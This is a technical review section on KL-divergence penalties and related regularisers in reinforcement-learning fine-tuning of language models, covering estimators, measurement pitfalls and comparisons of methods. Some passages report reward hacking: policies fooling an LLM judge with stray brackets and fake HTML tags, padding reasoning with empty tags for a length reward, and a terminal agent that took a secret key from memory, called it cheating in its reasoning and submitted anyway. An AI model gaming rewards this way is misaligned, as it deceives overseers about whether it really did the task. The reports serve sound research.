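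In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison. They trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on MATH, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and tested them on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions.

| Placement | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | correct on average | stable |
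| k1 in the loss | zero on average | unstable at several values of β |
| k3 in the reward | wrong | partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | wrong | stable |

With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. The paper lists the Qwen run at β = 0.1 as unstable in one place and stable in another. Liu and colleagues found a milder effect in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with β = 0.5, where training with k1 in the loss was almost indistinguishable from training with no penalty. Both results fit a term that contributes only noise, since the harm from noise will depend on the model and the settings.

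Between the two stable versions, k1 in the reward gave the better scores. At β = 0.05 its advantage over k3 in the loss was as follows, in relative terms rather than percentage points:

| Model | Mathematics | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

Shah and colleagues attribute the advantage to the correct gradient, and a further test supports this explanation. They trained Qwen at β = 0.1 with k1 or k3 in both the reward and the loss, which makes the gradient correct for either estimator. Both versions beat k3 in the loss alone.

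But they compared the methods at equal β, not at equal divergence. A higher β lowered scores throughout, so a method that restrains the policy more at the same β will look worse for that reason alone. The policies trained with k3 in the loss had lower forward KL from the reference model and higher entropy, which suggests a stronger restraint, although this version reduces forward KL directly. When Tang and Munos compared the two at equal KL, they found little difference. The case against k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward is strong, but the size of the gap between the other two is still uncertain.

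Shah and colleagues also trained on samples from outdated copies of the policy, where none of the four versions of the penalty has a correct gradient. For both a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on arithmetic puzzles and Qwen2.5 on MATH, runs with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stayed stable, while runs with the other two versions or no penalty did not.

Noise in a correct gradient also affects training. Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive reviews five times with the ordinary k1 gradient and five times with the gradient of their own lower-noise estimator. Reward and KL divergence varied a great deal across the k1 runs and much less across the others. They then trained 18 models with each method at values of β from 0.01 to 0.1. Of the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL, 76% used the lower-noise estimator.

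### False readings

A negative average is the easiest false reading to notice, and it is often only sampling noise. In the two-reply example, the average of k1 is below zero 31% of the time with four sampled replies and 4% of the time with sixteen. If the average stays negative as more samples are added, the text probably did not come from the distribution that the software is scoring, because the expected value of k1 over the policy's own samples cannot be negative.

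Truncated sampling can make the KL estimate wrong. Many samplers leave out unlikely tokens, for example by keeping only the most probable ones that together reach 80%. Suppose the policy gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, while the reference model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The true divergence is 0.044 nats. With this cut-off the sampler always writes A. If the software scores A with the policy's untruncated probability, every sample has a k1 of −0.12 and a k3 of 0.007, which is also wrong but looks plausible. The documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that if the tokens come from a distribution other than the one being scored, the result is still nonnegative but estimates neither direction of KL. Sampling at one temperature (a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities) and scoring at another causes the same kind of error.

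Stale samples also distort the estimate. Suppose the current policy generates A and B equally often, as in the original example, but the samples came from an earlier version that generated B only 30% of the time. k1 then averages 0.07 nats and k3 averages 0.39, while the true KL is 0.51. Weighting each sample by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it restores 0.51 for both. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that the KL term in GRPO omits this weight.

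*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open Chinese model, restores the importance weight. This also corrects the token-level gradient of k3, because differentiating the weight supplies the term that is missing when k3 is used directly as a loss. According to the report, the uncorrected version caused noisy updates that degraded the model's samples, especially on tokens much less probable under the policy than under the reference model. For a whole reply, however, the weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. A ratio of 1.01 on each of 1,000 tokens gives a weight of about 21,000, so a few samples can dominate the average.

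Numerical mismatch between the sampler and the trainer can produce a nonzero KL reading before training starts. If the software takes the policy's probabilities from the sampler and the reference model's from the training program, the reading includes any disagreement between the two programs. This disagreement does not cancel out, because its average over the sampler's text is itself a KL divergence and cannot be negative. At 0.001 nats per token, it adds ten nats to the reading for a 10,000-token reply. Some training methods correct for the mismatch or discard the samples it affects most. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's guide to failed runs, Verma (2026) recommends detecting the mismatch by measuring KL against text generated in the standard 16-bit number format whenever a speed-up has changed the model's outputs.

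Padding causes more mundane errors. Software processes replies in batches and fills the shorter ones with padding tokens. For example, a 100-token reply with a divergence of ten nats might be padded to 1,000 tokens. If the software counts the padding as zero and averages over all 1,000 positions, it reports 0.01 nats per token instead of 0.1. If it scores the padding as text, it adds ratios for tokens the policy never chose.

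Even without padding errors, the method of averaging can greatly change the reported divergence. If a 10-token reply has a divergence of 5 nats and a 1,000-token reply has 10 nats, averaging within each reply and then across replies, as the GRPO formula does, gives 0.255 nats per token. Dividing the total by the number of tokens in the batch, as Shah and colleagues did with their training objective, gives 0.015. The average per reply is 7.5 nats. In a loss, the choice also changes the penalty. Under the GRPO formula, a nat in the long reply is penalized a hundredth as much as a nat in the short one.

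### Checking a KL meter

The easiest check is to compare the policy with the reference model before the first update, when the two are still identical and every token's log ratio should be zero. An average near zero is not enough, because positive and negative errors can cancel in k1. If different programs compute the two sets of probabilities, this check measures the mismatch between them. Subtracting that mismatch from later readings gives only a rough correction, since it may change as the policy does.

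During training, the average of r over sampled tokens is a useful test of whether the samples match the probabilities. It should be 1, apart from sampling noise. It equals 1 plus the average of k3 minus the average of k1, so it can be computed wherever both are recorded. In the truncated example it is 1.125, and in the stale one 1.32. Most of the errors above would go unnoticed on a dashboard that showed only k3. The test works best on single tokens, because over whole replies a few enormous values can leave the average far from 1 even when nothing is wrong. It also misses some faults. For instance, if the software wrongly counts padding with a ratio of exactly 1, the average moves towards 1 while the measured divergence falls.

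A small case with a known answer is better for finding padding and averaging errors. A developer can run the measurement code on two one-token replies with fixed probabilities, confirm that it gives 0.51, and then repeat the test with padding added and with replies of unequal length. If the samples come from the reference model instead, k1 should be −0.37, the negative of the forward KL. That result confirms that the code has not swapped the two models.

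None of these checks tests the gradient. To test it, the developer can start from a policy that has already diverged from the supervised model, set the reward to zero, and train on the penalty alone, as Tang and Munos did in their artificial problem. The divergence should fall steadily towards zero. With k1 in the loss, it will fluctuate or grow, even though it is measured correctly.

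## Comparisons of methods for limiting divergence

A developer who computes the penalty correctly still has to choose β, which poorly predicts how far the policy will move. In the summarisation runs of Stiennon and colleagues, halving β increased the divergence fivefold. Researchers have tried adjusting β during the run, moving the reference model, applying the penalty only to correct replies, and replacing the penalty. Most compared their method with a fixed β, but seldom with the other alternatives. In the gold-model experiments, a fixed penalty acted much like early stopping, so a new method has to outperform well-timed early stopping to be worth using.

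### A controller for β

Ziegler and colleagues introduced the adaptive controller in 2019 because they wanted runs with different random seeds to end at the same divergence, which would make them comparable. After each KL measurement, the software computes a relative error and adjusts β:

e = clip((KL − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2)

β ← β(1 + 0.1e).

Suppose the target is 6 nats and the measured divergence is 9. The policy is 50% over the target, the clip reduces this to 20%, and β rises by 2%. If the divergence stays that high, β doubles after about 35 steps. A reading of 60 nats would have the same effect as one of 9, so a single outlier changes β very little. The adjustment is slow, but a style run had about 2,000 batches, which is enough time for β to adjust.

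β keeps rising while the divergence is above the target and keeps falling while it is below, so it settles only where the two match. This makes a target easier to reuse than β itself. If a developer doubles all the rewards, the controller finds a larger β and the policy still ends at the target. The controller also costs almost nothing, because the software measures the divergence anyway.

Schulman and colleagues had used a cruder rule for the divergence from the previous policy, doubling β when the divergence exceeded 1.5 times the target and halving it when the divergence fell below the target divided by 1.5. The starting value of β hardly mattered, but the method did worse than clipping. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes the 2019 rule with 0.2 in place of 0.1, which lets β double in about 18 steps. The controller in *Pixelis* (2026) aims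 for 0.15 nats per token and also responds to the accumulated error and to how fast the error is changing, so that β settles sooner and overshoots less. When the divergence is 50% over the target, the part that responds to the current error raises β by 2.25%, about as much as the 2019 rule does.

Most developers have nevertheless gone back to a small fixed β or, with verifiable rewards, often to no penalty at all. According to Lambert, the TRL training library deleted its controller in a rewrite, and another library, open-instruct, uses a constant β of 0.05. Lambert gives no reason for the change. One likely reason is that a controller needs a target, and the right target differs between reward models. Another may be that reply length changes. Ziegler and colleagues trained on continuations of exactly 24 tokens, but a reasoning model's replies can double in length during training. If the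 divergence per token stays the same, the total doubles, and a controller with a target for the total raises β even though nothing has gone wrong. There is also little evidence that an adaptive β gives better replies than a fixed one that ends at the same divergence.

### Resetting the reference model

With a fixed reference model, the penalty applies to every change since the start of training, including improvements. A developer can instead replace the reference with a copy of the current policy every few hundred steps and keep the same β. The penalty then applies only to changes since the last reset.

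In theory, this achieves nothing that a smaller β would not. The ideal policy for the first round is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). After a reset that policy is the new reference, so the ideal policy for the second round is proportional to

π_ref exp(r/β) · exp(r/β) = π_ref exp(2r/β).

After k rounds the exponent is kr/β, the same as after one round with a coefficient of β/k. In the two-reply example with β = 0.5, where only B earns a reward, the first round raises B from 10% to 45% and the second raises it to 86%. One round at β = 0.25 also raises B to 86%. The equivalence holds if every round reaches its optimum, and *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) states it too.

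In the second round of this example, the policy moves 0.36 nats from the new reference but ends 1.58 nats from the original. A dashboard that shows only the first figure leaves out most of the change. A developer who resets the reference should therefore keep the supervised model and continue measuring divergence from it.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested whether resets and a smaller β are equivalent in practice. They trained four small policies with GRPO to summarise Reddit posts, used an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model as the true reward, and reset the reference every 200 steps. For the Pythia policies they searched for the best β between 0.03 and 0.10 with a fixed reference, and between 0.2 and 0.4 with resets. The table gives the percentage of summaries that the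 gold model preferred to the dataset's own:

| Policy | SFT | Fixed reference | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

By the formula, five rounds at β = 0.3 with resets should match a run at β = 0.06 without them. After 1,200 steps, the two runs had similar proxy rewards, as expected, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets. No fixed β in the sweep matched the resets on gold reward at the same divergence from the starting model. A further test kept the original reference and lowered the coefficient to β/k in round k, which gave each round the same ideal policy as with resets. This schedule did better than a constant β but worse than the resets.

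Ackermann and colleagues explain the gap by what happens late in each round. At first the proxy reward climbs quickly, and the gradient of the reward with respect to the policy's weights spikes. After the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks, and so does the reward model's error on the policy's own replies. The next round then starts in a region where the reward model is more accurate. If this is right, the valuable steps come after the reward has stopped rising, when a developer might easily end the round to save compute. Longer rounds gave a better trade-off, but the team found that 400 steps per round took too much compute.

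Part of the gap may come from the KL estimator. The team put the penalty in the loss with TRL's standard estimator, presumably k3, whose gradient follows forward KL, while the β/k equivalence holds for reverse KL. Under forward KL, two rounds at β = 0.5 would take reply B to 85%, but one round at β = 0.25 would take it only to 78%. Resets and a smaller β would then have somewhat different target policies.

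The advantage of resetting the reference also depends on the task and the algorithm. On general instructions, resets won 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% of comparisons at three model sizes, while an ordinary KL penalty won 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8%. With DPO, resets changed the win rate by less than two points. In Zhang and Zhang's mathematics experiments, GRPO averaged 42.6 with a fixed reference and 42.4 or 42.5 with resets, while their own algorithm averaged 33.0 with a fixed reference and 46.6 with resets. Under the optimal policy, r − β log(π/π_ref) is the same for every reply to a given prompt, and their algorithm trains the policy to equalize this quantity across replies. A fixed reference gives the algorithm only one target policy, and resets let later rounds go beyond it.

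The best-known reset schedule comes from NVIDIA's work on prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL) and has no set interval. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with β = 0.0001. The team reset the reference when validation scores fell sharply or stopped improving, and cleared the optimiser state at the same time. The first run ended in instability and falling scores. The second began with a reset and kept the same set-up, and scores improved again. The team reset the reference twice more, during the sixth and seventh runs, when it also doubled the number of replies per prompt. Only the second run comes close to isolating the effect of resetting the reference, and even there clearing the optimiser state could explain the recovery.

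The NVIDIA team used resets because the KL term can come to dominate the loss. This seems unlikely for ordinary replies, since at β = 0.0001 a divergence of 100 nats lowers the reward by only 0.01. However, the team used k3, which can take enormous values on tokens that the policy now rarely generates. Dominance is still not the whole explanation, because a smaller β would then work as well as resets, and in the summarisation tests it did not.

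*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) describes a more gradual version of a reset, which uses a moving average of the policy's weights as the reference. If the average moves 1% of the way towards the current policy at each step and the policy stays fixed, the average covers half the distance to it in 69 steps. Like a reset, this method does not limit the policy's total distance from the supervised model.

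### Gradient regularisation

If resets work by leading the policy to regions where the reward's gradient is small, a developer can look for such regions directly. Ackermann and colleagues dropped the KL penalty and trained the policy to maximise

E[r] − γ‖∇E[r]‖²,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's weights and γ sets the strength. They call this gradient regularisation.

The argument for it is that two nearly identical replies should be about equally good. Suppose such a pair differs by 2 in proxy score, so the reward model predicts that people will prefer one of them 88% of the time. If their true rewards differ by at most 0.2, people will actually prefer that reply no more than 55% of the time, and the reward model is off by at least 33 percentage points. A policy on a narrow peak of the proxy reward writes many more such pairs than a policy on a broad plateau.

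The formal proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise. Text is discrete, and it isn't obvious how to measure whether two replies are nearly identical. The proof also shows only that sharp peaks imply errors. A plateau can be wrong too, and Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method might then steer the policy towards it.

The software computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it, and computes the gradient again on the same replies. The difference between the two gradients gives the direction to move the weights to make the gradient smaller. In the team's mathematics runs, this lengthened the weight update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Writing the replies took 7.4 seconds, so each step took about 1% longer overall.

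For the test on general instructions, GPT-4.1 nano supplied the training preferences and judged the results. These are the percentages of replies it preferred to reference replies, for three sizes of Qwen2.5:

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No regularisation | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| Reference resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
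| Gradient regularisation | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

The team repeated the whole process twice at 1.5 billion parameters, with new supervised and reward models. Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty all three times, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. Resets beat it when the reward model was most accurate, by 42.4% to 40.2%.

The gap was wider when a small language model judged answers to school mathematics problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy started at 37.5% true accuracy. It fell to 1.9% without regularisation, but rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation. Policies had learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune β or γ for these runs, so gradient regularisation's 12-point lead over the KL penalty may partly reflect a poor choice of β. When answers were checked exactly, the KL penalty lowered the 0.5-billion-parameter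 policy's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%, while gradient regularisation raised it to 56.2%.

Gradient regularisation addresses errors in the reward rather than constraining divergence, so it does not protect skills that the reward never covers.

### Anchor samples from the reference model

Even with an exact reward, a policy can improve on its training problems and get worse on new ones. Huang and colleagues developed ARMOR after testing a range of values for the KL penalty coefficient β. Weak penalties only delayed the decline on new problems, and β = 1 stopped the policy from improving. The results were the same with the k2 and k3 estimators of KL divergence. When they used the original base model as the reference instead of the best checkpoint, performance deteriorated rapidly.

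The earlier example of a lost method helps explain why weak penalties fail. If the policy stops using one of two equally common methods, this adds at most 0.69 nats of reverse KL, which at β = 0.001 lowers the penalised reward by only 0.0007.

At β = 1 the penalty for the same loss is 0.69, most of the value of a correct answer. But the penalty on learning rises in the same proportion, because the penalty applies equally to giving up a good method and giving up a mistake. If the reference solves a problem one time in ten, the ideal policy at β = 1 solves it only 23% of the time. If the reference solves it half the time, the ideal policy solves it 73% of the time.

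ARMOR removes the penalty and changes the training samples. For each prompt, the current policy writes 15 of the 16 replies in the group, and the reference model supplies a correct reply, called the anchor. ARMOR draws four replies from the reference model to find a correct one, which increases the computation needed to generate text by about 25%. Suppose the policy now uses a particular method in one reply out of a hundred. Its 15 replies include that method in only 14% of groups, so training rarely has a chance to reinforce it. If the reference model still uses the method half the time, the anchor supplies it in half of the groups. The anchors have to be correct because including wrong replies from the reference model pushed the policy away from that model and made training less stable.

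The second part of ARMOR changes the probability ratio that PPO-style algorithms clip. In place of the policy's probability π, it uses the mixture απ + (1 − α)π_ref, in both the new and the old policy. With an upper clipping limit of 1 + ε, a token's probability can then rise in one update to

(1 + ε)π_old + ε[(1 − α)/α]π_ref.

With α = 15/16 and ε = 0.28, the values for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math, a token with a probability of 0.001 under the policy and 0.5 under the reference could ordinarily rise only to 0.00128. With the mixture, it can rise to about 0.0106. A method that the policy has nearly abandoned can therefore recover much faster if the reference still gives it substantial probability.

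Huang and colleagues compared the best ordinary checkpoint with the best checkpoint after further training with ARMOR, using average accuracy on three mathematics competitions. DAPO is a variant of GRPO, and QAE is another algorithm that changes how rewards are compared within a group.

| Model and algorithm | Before ARMOR | After ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 40.6 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, QAE | 43.1 | 44.8 |
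| Qwen3-8B, DAPO | 45.6 | 54.3 |

The checkpoints were chosen by their scores on one of the three competitions, which somewhat inflates the averages. The DAPO models also gained on the other two competitions and on tests of science and general knowledge. The QAE model lost between one and two points on the science and general knowledge tests. Training a policy to imitate the best checkpoint, an alternative method, added less than one point to the mathematics average.

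The method needed both the mixture and the anchors. With the mixture alone, scores rose at first and later collapsed, while training with only the anchors was stable but reached a lower peak. Starting from a checkpoint that had already declined also worked, although scores peaked lower than when starting from the best checkpoint.

Resetting the reference also helped on Qwen2.5-Math with DAPO, where updating it every 80, 120 or 160 steps gave better results than never updating it. On Qwen3, updating the reference at every step sped up early learning but led to a later decline. A reference that changes at every step can hardly restore anything the policy has just lost. Freezing the reference after 110 or 180 steps prevented the decline.

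### A penalty on correct replies only

A more direct way to spare useful changes is to leave mistakes out of the penalty. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* proposes keeping only the part of forward KL that compares the mix of correct replies. The method, called CoKL, penalises

KL(π_ref⁺‖π⁺),

where the plus sign means that the distribution covers correct replies only. A policy that becomes right more often without changing the proportions of its correct methods incurs no penalty. The ideal policy is always right and uses the reference's mix of methods, whatever the value of β.

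The gradient has two parts. One raises the probability of the reference's correct replies, and the other lowers the probability of the policy's correct replies. When both sets of replies have the same mix of methods, the parts cancel on average. If the policy uses a method less often than the reference does, the first part is stronger for that method and increases its use.

The researchers tested CoKL on Qwen3 models that they trained first on mathematics and then on conversation. Before the second stage, they collected the reference model's correct answers to mathematics problems, and during that stage they applied the penalty on those problems. CoKL needs an automatic check only for the skill the developer wants to protect, so it can be used with a learned reward on the new task, as it was here.

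In each cell below, the first number is the mathematics skill retained, where 100 means the model lost nothing and 0 means it lost as much as a model trained without a penalty. The second is the improvement in conversation, as a percentage of the unpenalized model's improvement.

| Penalty | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, all replies | 68 / 85 | 26 / 102 | −340 / 78 |
| Reverse KL, correct replies | 48 / 87 | 5 / 102 | 4 / 89 |
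| Forward KL, all replies | 71 / 93 | 73 / 98 | 45 / 102 |
| Forward KL, correct replies | 74 / 95 | 73 / 98 | 43 / 104 |
| CoKL | 72 / 101 | 75 / 101 | 46 / 104 |

The direction of the divergence mattered far more than restricting it to correct replies. All three forward penalties retained much more mathematics than the reverse ones at the two larger sizes. Restricting reverse KL to correct replies reduced retention at the two smaller sizes. CoKL had the best average of the two numbers at every size, but it led the next-best method by only 1.4 to 2.4 points, and the results have no error bars. The score of −340 means that the 4-billion-parameter model lost over four times as much as it did with no penalty, which looks more like a failed run than a typical effect of reverse KL.

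The forward penalties all train on replies that the reference model wrote, so they work partly by rehearsing old material, like the pretraining text in InstructGPT. When the researchers removed that part of CoKL, retention at 1.7 billion parameters fell from 75 to 4. The conversation scores come from a reward model, so a score above 100 does not necessarily mean better conversation.

A small simulation gives clearer evidence for the restriction itself. Each problem had several correct actions, and the researchers could compute every probability exactly. Among policies that succeeded about 96% of the time, those trained with CoKL kept using more of the correct actions than those trained with other penalties. In a real run, the main added computation is generating and checking extra replies to the old problems. The researchers used eight old problems per batch to save compute, even though sixteen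 preserved substantially more mathematical ability.

### Averaging the weights

Developers can also reduce divergence after training, by averaging the weights of the trained policy with those of its starting point:

w = a·w_policy + (1 − a)·w_start.

Setting a = 1 gives the trained policy, and setting a = 0 gives the starting model. A developer can try many values of a after a single training run, while each value of β requires a separate run.

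For small changes, the averaged model with a = 0.5 should keep half of the reward gain at a quarter of the divergence, according to the square-root relation that Bai and colleagues observed. But a policy stopped at that divergence during training would also have about half the gain, so by this reasoning averaging has no advantage over early stopping. Any advantage has to come from larger changes, or from skills that the reward does not measure.

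*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) compared model averaging with KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Larger penalties reduced the loss of old skills to some extent, but averaging gave a much better trade-off between those skills and the reward. *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) likewise found that merged models scored better on language tasks than the RLHF model, and on average better than the SFT model. But merging substantially reduced the reward, so the researchers proposed merging a little at every training step, which lets later updates recover the lost reward.

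Elastic Resets, an earlier method that Ackermann and colleagues describe, keeps a moving average of the policy's weights and periodically resets the policy to that average. The average then restarts from the initial model. An elastic reset moves the policy part of the way back toward the initial model, whereas a reference reset leaves the policy unchanged.

### What each method limits

The evidence for these methods comes from different tasks and baselines, so the table does not rank them.

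| Method | What it limits | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed β | Total divergence, by an amount that is hard to predict | Acted like early stopping in gold-model runs | Tuning β |
| Adaptive β | Total divergence, at a chosen target | Makes runs comparable; little evidence of better replies | Choosing the target |
| Reference resets | Divergence since the last reset | Large gains on summaries for three of four policies; no consistent gain on instructions or with GRPO on mathematics | Many more training steps |
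| Gradient regularisation | Sharpness of the reward around the policy | Beat a tuned KL penalty on instructions at three model sizes | About 1% more time per step; tuning γ |
| ARMOR | Loss of the reference's correct methods | Gains of 1.7 to 8.7 points in mathematics after ordinary training had peaked | About 25% more text generation |
| CoKL | Changes in the mix of correct replies | Best balance of old and new skills at three sizes, by a small margin | Extra replies and an automatic check |
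| Weight averaging | Distance between the final weights and the starting weights | Better trade-off than three KL penalties, but lower reward | Almost none |

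## Reports from full training runs and how they are monitored

Many of the recipes developers published in 2025 and 2026 use none of these methods and do not limit divergence from a reference model. Most of them use verifiable rewards to train models to reason or act as agents. Lambert describes a KL penalty to a reference model as the most popular form of control in RLHF as of 2026, so the recipes without one are a poor guide to training with a learned reward model.

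### Recipes with and without a penalty

The Chinese company Zhipu AI removed the KL term from reasoning training for its large open model GLM-5 "to accelerate RL improvement", according to the model's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026). The β in the loss formula, set to 2, limits the mismatch between the training software and the sampler and is not a penalty coefficient. According to Lambert, the recipes for Moonshot AI's Kimi models, from K2 to K3, have neither a KL penalty nor a reference model.

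In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model to do tasks in a computer terminal. A small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward overall, so they set its coefficient, β, to 0. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 16.1% to 28.8%. It also improved on tasks it had not trained on, from 44.0% to 53.5% at fixing bugs in real software and from 73.3% to 91.1% on competition mathematics. Neither of these two tests covers conversation or writing, where a loss of old skills might be more likely.

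*Kevin* (2025) tried a KL penalty because its model, which writes small programs for graphics processors, had begun to produce nonsensical and repetitive text. The reward stopped rising with β = 0.001 but kept rising with β = 0. Replacing the penalty with a tight cap on the size of the gradient worked.

*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite. The team trained a trillion-parameter model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, starting directly from the pretrained model. In the first stage they used a penalty coefficient of β = 0.0001 and reset the reference every 400 steps. When they removed the penalty in a test on a 104-billion-parameter model, the gap between the training software's probabilities and the sampler's grew without limit, entropy collapsed and the reward crashed. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) also found that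 training easily collapsed without a penalty, and that β = 0.0001 was enough to prevent it.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the recipes differ in what restrains the policy besides a KL penalty. In GLM-5 and TMAX, the software ignores tokens whose probabilities under the policy and the sampler differ too much, and Kevin's training capped the gradient. Ring-Zero's algorithm caps the weight of each token but lets every token contribute to the update, however far the policy has already moved. The KL penalty may therefore have provided a limit on drift from the sampler that the algorithm lacked. This would fit how the run without the penalty failed, with a growing gap between trainer and sampler. Tang and colleagues also dropped the penalty in their second stage, after closing most of that gap by retraining the original model on shortened correct answers from the first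 stage.

None of the reports isolates the effect of the penalty well. The GLM-5 team gives a reason for removing it but no comparison. Ivison and colleagues describe their comparison in one sentence and don't report a coefficient. The Kevin team tried only one value, and Tang and colleagues ran their test on a model a tenth the size of the main one. Developers also choose what to publish, and they usually describe the settings that worked in more detail than the runs they abandoned. The reports are good evidence that developers can train strong reasoning models and agents without a reference model, but weak evidence that removing the penalty made those models stronger.

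### Why verifiable rewards leave more room

A program that compares an answer with a known one is as accurate for strange replies as for ordinary ones, unlike a reward model. Lambert says this resistance to overoptimisation is why the penalty plays a smaller role in reasoning training. Such training also has to move the policy a long way. Tang and colleagues note that a pretrained model rarely writes step-by-step derivations, so a strong pull towards it would work against the purpose of the run. On-policy training tends to keep the policy fairly close to the starting model even without a penalty.

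The argument depends on the quality of the check. For a later version of TMAX, the team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to review all 14,601 training tasks. The model flagged 76% for tests too weak to confirm that the agent had done the whole task and 11% for giving away the answer, and it found no fault in only 8%. The team then repaired most of the faulty tasks. These figures come from one model's review, and a weak test does harm only if the policy exploits it, but they show that a "verifiable" reward can be far from the true one.

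The trained agent sometimes looked for shortcuts. In one test, it was supposed to break a cipher but instead imported the secret key from the program's memory, described this as cheating in its reasoning, and submitted the result anyway. The attempt scored zero. In the visual-spatial work, the researchers added a reward for length to discourage empty reasoning, but the policy collected it by adding more empty tags.

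### Drift from the sampler in long episodes

In the runs of Ivison and colleagues, instability grew with the number of turns, and training often collapsed after about 300 steps. Episodes commonly took more than 20 turns. In *RAGEN* (2025), agents trained on simple games also improved early and then often collapsed. In *Turn-PPO* (2025), multi-turn runs with GRPO collapsed with or without the KL penalty.

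Long episodes widen the gap between policy and sampler in at least two ways. They contain more tokens, so small differences in probability have more chances to accumulate. They also take longer to finish because the agent has to wait for commands to run. The software keeps updating the policy in the meantime to avoid leaving the hardware idle, and in TMAX the sampler could lag up to four steps behind. More turns usually mean more tokens and more delay, so the observation about turns does not distinguish between these causes.

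A theorem in Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, makes the effect of length precise. Each update raises an estimate of the reward calculated from the sampler's text. The true gain can fall short of this estimate by at most

2ξ T(T − 1) D²,

where ξ is the largest possible reward, T is the length of the reply in tokens, and D is the largest total variation between the policy's and the sampler's next-token probabilities at any position. If a reply becomes ten times longer, D has to be about ten times smaller for the same guarantee. With a maximum reward of 1 and 1,000 tokens, the possible shortfall already reaches 1 at D = 0.0007. Practical systems allow much larger shifts on single tokens, so the theorem explains why length matters but does not supply a usable threshold.

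### Masking tokens by measured divergence

PPO's clipping is a crude way to limit this drift, because it looks only at the ratio between two probabilities. Qi and colleagues compare two tokens:

| | Sampler's probability | Policy's probability | Ratio | Probability moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 |
| Common token | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

With the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, clipping stops further change to the rare token, whose probability has hardly changed in absolute terms, but allows further change to the common token, whose probability has already fallen by almost 0.2.

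Their method, divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), uses the amount of probability moved. For each token the software does three things:

1. It measures the divergence between the sampler's and the policy's next-token distributions. The cheapest version uses only the token that the sampler chose and takes the absolute difference between its two probabilities.
2. It checks whether the update would push the policy further from the sampler. This is the case if the reply scored above average and the token is already more probable under the policy, or if the reply scored below average and the token is already less probable.
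3. If the update would push further and the divergence exceeds a threshold δ, the software ignores the token. Otherwise the token counts in full.

TMAX uses δ = 0.1. At this value, the rare token stays in the update, and the common token is excluded if the update would lower its probability further. An update that moves the policy back towards the sampler is never excluded.

Qi and colleagues tested DPPO on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable method should eventually solve all of them. Methods without a limit on drift collapsed even at very low learning rates, while DPPO came close to 100%. The choice of anchor mattered as much as the limit. Many open-source programs recompute the old policy's probabilities in the training software and measure drift from those, which leaves out the mismatch with the sampler.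 When the team changed DPPO to do the same, it collapsed too. Measuring from the sampler's probabilities also avoids the recomputation, saving about a quarter of the training compute.

They then looked for the updates that destabilised training. Starting from a method with no limit, they blocked updates only for tokens in below-average replies whose probability had fallen by at least 0.5. This stabilised the run, although such tokens made up at most 0.5% of updates. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose. A few tokens can therefore destabilise a run even when the average gap is small, so it makes sense to log the largest gap as well. Ivison and colleagues did this for Qwen 3.5 and saw frequent spikes, which shrank dramatically when they computed the model's final layer in 32-bit precision. In their terminal runs, DPPO and more attempts per task both reduced collapse, but neither removed the instability.

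The GLM-5 team uses a related rule called IcePop. It compares the training software's probability for each token with the sampler's, both computed from the same weights, and ignores the token if one is more than twice the other (β = 2). In Tang and colleagues' set-up, IcePop postponed collapse from about step 800 to step 2,700. Their own correction, which uses the ratio of the training software's current probability to the sampler's, kept the run stable.

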